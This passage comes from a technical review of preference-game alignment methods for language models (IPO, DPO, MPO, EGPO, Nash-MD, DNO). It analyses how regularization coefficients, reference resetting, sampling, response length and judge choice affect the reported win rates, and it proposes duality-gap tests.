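| 0.001 | 58.0% | 53.3% |

IPO performed about the same with coefficients between 0.01 and 0.002, then lost 11 points when the coefficient was halved to 0.001. DPO declined steadily below 0.01. These runs had a single iteration, so the opponent never changed and a preference cycle cannot explain the drops. The drops also suggest that η still matters somewhat despite the optimizer's rescaling. If an annealed language-model run deteriorated at a small coefficient, that alone would therefore not be evidence of the spiral that mirror descent produces in small games.

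### Noise and clipped penalties

Policy-gradient training departs from the theory in other ways. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists the differences for an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. One noisy gradient step replaces each exact update, each prompt contributes only one comparison, and the code clips the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, which biases the KL term whenever clipping occurs.

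Clipping matters more as τ falls. At the regularized equilibrium, two responses whose win rates differ by 0.4 have log-ratios to μ that differ by 0.4/τ, which is 4 at τ = 0.1 and 50 at τ = 0.008. Once a log-ratio passes the clip, the penalty on that response stops growing, so an annealed run could lose its damping well before τ reaches the theoretical threshold for the spiral.

Existing guarantees for noisy updates are too loose to be informative at language-model scale. For EGPO, Zhou and colleagues show that noise adds a tracking error of at most 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ, where σ² measures the noise and |Y| is the number of possible responses. A single yes-or-no comparison has σ² of at most 1/4. With σ² = 1/4, 100-token responses, a vocabulary of 50,000 and τ = 0.008, the bound is about 135,000 nats. This is a worst case over all strings, and actual runs may do much better.

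### Moving the reference in MPO

Wang and colleagues compared a moving reference with a fixed one more directly. They trained Gemma-2B for safety in three rounds, using a different third of the prompts in each.

A separate cost model scored the responses, giving safer answers lower scores. On one test set, the average score fell from 6.4 for the starting model to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after the three rounds, so each round improved the score by about half as much as the one before. GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers 79.5% of the time and the starting model's 9.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a score of −4.2, close to the result of a single round.

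In an ablation, the version with a moving reference clearly beat one with a fixed reference. Wang and colleagues read this as confirmation of the theory, since a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the moving-reference run had a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model. After three rounds at τ, the original reference has an effective weight of τ/3, and any weaker penalty would help if safer answers lie further from that model.

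An annealed control run would separate these explanations. It would keep the original reference and use τ, τ/2 and τ/3 in the three rounds, matching the effective weight of the moving reference in each round. In the three-response game, the two approaches differed by less than a percentage point after three rounds, a difference that would be hard to detect in a language model.

Safety is also a poor test of whether a small coefficient τ causes problems. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is a single, well-defined dimension. If people broadly agree on which answers are safer, their preferences contain few cycles, and mirror descent is unlikely to circle the equilibrium, however small τ becomes.

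The Llama-3-8B experiment used broader prompts and ran for four rounds. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 33.8 after the first round and only to 34.0 after the fourth. These benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and instruction following, so the scores are weak evidence of how close the policy came to an equilibrium of the preference game.

### Sampling and loss design in EGPO's comparison

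Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for 10 epochs with each of six methods and compared each method's two best checkpoints. A second Gemma model supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation. The table gives the range of win rates against the reference model and against EGPO.

| Method | Win rate against μ | Win rate against EGPO |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, regression loss | 72.8–72.9% | 44.0–46.7% |
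| Mirror descent, broad sampling | 71.8–72.8% | 42.1–43.6% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 46.9–49.4% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the policy | 66.3–66.8% | 33.8–35.2% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 55.1–55.2% | 25.8–26.4% |

MPO, the only method here with a moving reference, won 52.8% to 54.8% of its matches against mirror descent with a fixed reference. It lost narrowly to EGPO, which also keeps its reference fixed. These results don't clearly show whether moving the reference helps, particularly because MPO ran in its official code while EGPO and several baselines ran in custom trainers.

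Other design choices made a larger difference. The mirror-descent and online IPO runs use similar losses, but mirror descent trains on pairs from a broad distribution, which Zhou and colleagues approximate by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature. Mirror descent beat online IPO, which trains on the policy's ordinary samples, between 57.6% and 58.9% of the time. That advantage is about as large as EGPO's over mirror descent. Broad sampling is also relevant to annealing because it would keep some losing responses in the training data as τ falls and they become rare in the policy's own samples.

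Nash-MD varied even more with its implementation. The version with a regression loss had a win rate of about 73% against the reference, while the policy-gradient version from the TRL library had only 55%. In small games with exact updates, Zhou and colleagues also found that the policy-gradient version converged only for large regularization coefficients. These results make the TRL trainer a doubtful choice for testing very small values of τ, although it makes a schedule for τ easy to implement. The gap in win rates could partly reflect poor tuning, since the comparison doesn't show how each version responds to different settings.

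In the small games, EGPO's advantage over the other methods was greatest at the smallest coefficient tested, 0.001, which matches the theory of optimistic updates. The language-model runs did not include a comparable sweep, so they can't show whether the same pattern holds for text.

The neural-network tests of optimistic multiplicative weights used abstract responses instead of text. Tiapkin and colleagues claim only that Nash Prox matches the best existing methods in practice. Nash Prox keeps τ constant, so this result doesn't test annealing either.

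### Resetting the reference at every iteration

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) is a useful extreme case because it has no penalty for drifting from the original model. In theory, each exact iteration is a step of plain mirror descent, and only the average of the policies is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented the practical version, which trains on pairs with a DPO loss and uses the latest policy as the reference.

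Each model went through three iterations of training. In each iteration, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o scored them alongside one of its own answers. GPT-4o then judged the trained models against itself and an older GPT-4. The table gives win rates statistically adjusted for response length.

| Model | Iteration | Against GPT-4o | Against older GPT-4 | Average length (characters) |
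|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Start | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| | 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| | 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| | 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | Start | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| | 1 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| | 2 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| | 3 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

Neither model obviously cycled or collapsed, but three iterations are too few to rule out cycling. Comparing a policy with outside opponents is also a poor way to detect cycling, because the policy can keep improving against GPT-4o while losing to its own earlier checkpoints. Tsai and colleagues did not evaluate the average policy to which the theoretical guarantee applies.

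One ablation gives weak evidence of forgetting. DNO reuses some training pairs from earlier iterations, up to 30% of those from the previous one. Without these pairs, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 9.9 points lower than in a matched run that kept them, which could mean that the model returned to behaviour it had already learned to avoid. The unadjusted win rate fell by only 3.5 points, about 1.4 standard errors, so most of the apparent effect depends on the length adjustment. Tsai and colleagues did not examine which behaviours, if any, returned.

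The study fixed its KL coefficient at 0.1. This coefficient is part of a DPO loss that treats every selected pair as a certain win, so it does not convert directly to a τ on the win-rate scale. Tsai and colleagues say that sweeping the coefficient while holding the margin between the paired scores fixed is a missing experiment.

Their results also show how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Three Llama runs with the same number of samples and the same score margin reached adjusted win rates of 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7% against GPT-4o. The lowest came from separate scripts with a cap on training steps, so the spread is not purely random, but it is still a reason not to read much into COMAL's 1.3-point lead over a tie.

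### Length, judges and the missing duality gap

Response length complicates most of these comparisons. In the COMAL experiment, iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind as its outputs rapidly became longer. Mistral's responses under DNO grew to more than five times their original length. If the preference model favours long answers, they may be part of the equilibrium rather than a sign that training failed without a pull towards μ. Lowering τ would then correctly lead the policy to the equilibrium, and the flaw would be in the preference model that defines the game.

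Evaluating with the training preference model, as Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues do, can test whether an algorithm solves its game, but not whether people prefer the result. In the DNO study, GPT-4o wrote example answers, scored the training responses, judged the final models and served as an opponent. Replacing it with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer reduced the Llama model's gain against GPT-4o from 13.6 points to 8.4. The drop could reflect worse scoring, or a bias in GPT-4o's judging towards models trained on its own scores.

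Win rates against the starting model can be misleading too. In the COMAL experiments, the INPO run with the large penalty had the highest win rate against the starting model, 77.0%, but lost to COMAL head to head. In the EGPO comparison, MPO scored slightly lower than Nash-MD against the reference but won 50.8% to 53.6% of their direct matches. Zhou and colleagues chose each method's checkpoints by win rate against the reference, so the chosen checkpoints may not be the ones closest to equilibrium.

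It is also unclear how often these games require a mixed equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* treats the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of the same game, with P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r gives each response a score and σ is the logistic function. In that case, the response with the highest score beats every other, and exact mirror descent converges without a penalty. A language-model test of annealing should therefore first check how often its preference model produces cycles among the responses the policy generates. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test intransitive preferences, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate a cycle only in the three-response game.

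The most important missing measurement is the duality gap. Finding the best opponent over all possible texts is infeasible, but training a new policy against a frozen one gives a lower bound on it, as Sokota and colleagues did for board games. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* already trains a second language model as the opponent in its summarization runs, and the same kind of opponent could be used to test the policy at the end of training.

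Such a test would need many prompts. Halving τ from 0.008 to 0.004 lowers the guaranteed limit on a rival's win rate from 53.7% to 51.8% when the rival keeps only the favoured 1% of the reference policy's responses. Distinguishing those rates at two standard errors with yes-or-no judgments takes about 5,900 comparisons for each policy, around seven times the size of AlpacaEval. Using the preference model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments would reduce that number, as would giving both policies the same prompts.
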